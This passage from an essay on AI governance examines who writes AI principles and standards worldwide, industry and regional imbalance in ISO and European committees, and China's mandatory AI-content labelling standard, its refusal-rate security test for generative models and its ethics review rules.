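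A more workable test is whether well-informed people would still disagree once they knew all the technical facts. If so, the legislature could decide the question itself or require the committee to publish the options it considered, with the arguments for each. Companies would lose little, and the Commission would have more information when deciding whether to cite the standard.

### Who writes principles and standards worldwide

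People outside Europe and North America have even less say in most of these texts. In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published a review of 200 AI guidelines and policy documents. About a third came from North America and nearly another third from western Europe, while South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 5 per cent. The researchers collected only documents in English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, so they will have missed some, particularly from Asia. But language alone cannot explain the small number from Africa or South America, since most governments there publish in one of these languages.

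The subjects that AI principles cover depend on who writes them, although a country that wrote none may still agree with those written elsewhere. Hagendorff found that AI guidelines hardly ever discussed hidden burdens such as low-paid data labelling, much of which companies send to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Intergovernmental texts partly correct this imbalance. Every UNESCO member state, for example, could take part in negotiating the organization's recommendation on AI ethics.

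ISO is formally more equal, because each participating country has one vote, whatever its size. But to influence a draft before the vote, a country needs experts with time and travel money, and many countries have few. Industry also has a large presence in ISO's committees. *Bias baked in* cites a 2004 study of ISO in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. These figures are too old to describe today's work on AI, but people who attend both JTC 21 and the international committee on AI told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international committee was much less diverse.

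This also affects Europe, because European bodies often adopt international texts. At the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO standards, and 81 per cent of CENELEC's came from IEC. More than a third of the documents JTC 21 was preparing closely resembled international ones. The consumer and trade union bodies that the EU funds have no automatic right to join the international committee, and would need roughly twice the resources to follow both it and JTC 21. By the time they see a text in JTC 21, companies may have been working on it for years.

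A participant's nationality can be misleading, too. In January 2025 a vice-president of the research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company, chaired the international committee, while ANSI, the American standards body, provided its secretariat. The Commission reportedly left ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, out of its request for AI standards because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. It gave the work to CEN and CENELEC, where both Microsoft and Huawei have taken part.

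### Standards and ethics review in China

The Chinese state has more direct authority over standards, because it approves national standards and makes some compulsory. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has set out how companies must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both with marks people can see or hear and with hidden data in the file. It took effect on the same day as a regulation requiring the labels, so companies did not have to wait for a committee to interpret the regulation.

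The Chinese authorities have also made political values part of a test for AI models. In 2024 the national committee on cybersecurity standards published security requirements for generative AI services, which list 31 risks. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A company has to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. China issued a national standard based on these requirements in 2025.

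An assessor can count an AI system's refusals as easily as a toy inspector can check whether a part fits inside a test cylinder. The test is possible because the Chinese state has already decided which political opinions are unacceptable, not because people in China agree about them. A European committee could write an equally clear test for fairness if someone with the authority chose the measure, but a clear test would not show that the measure was the right one.

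China uses ethics committees as well as standards. Under rules in force since December 2023, companies, universities and research institutes whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee. It needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the organisation. For some projects, such as algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, outside experts must also review the committee's decision. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published more detailed draft rules for applying this system to AI. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI.

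This resembles the ethical review of medical research. A committee can examine a particular project before it starts and consider harms that no standard lists, so Boddington and Ladd might prefer it to a checklist. But the company appoints its own committee, and the state decides which projects need a further review.

China's public authorities issue both the standards and the ethics rules, so the complaint that private bodies are making law does not apply. The democratic objection remains, because Chinese citizens may comment on many drafts but cannot vote out the government that decides which questions a model must refuse to answer.
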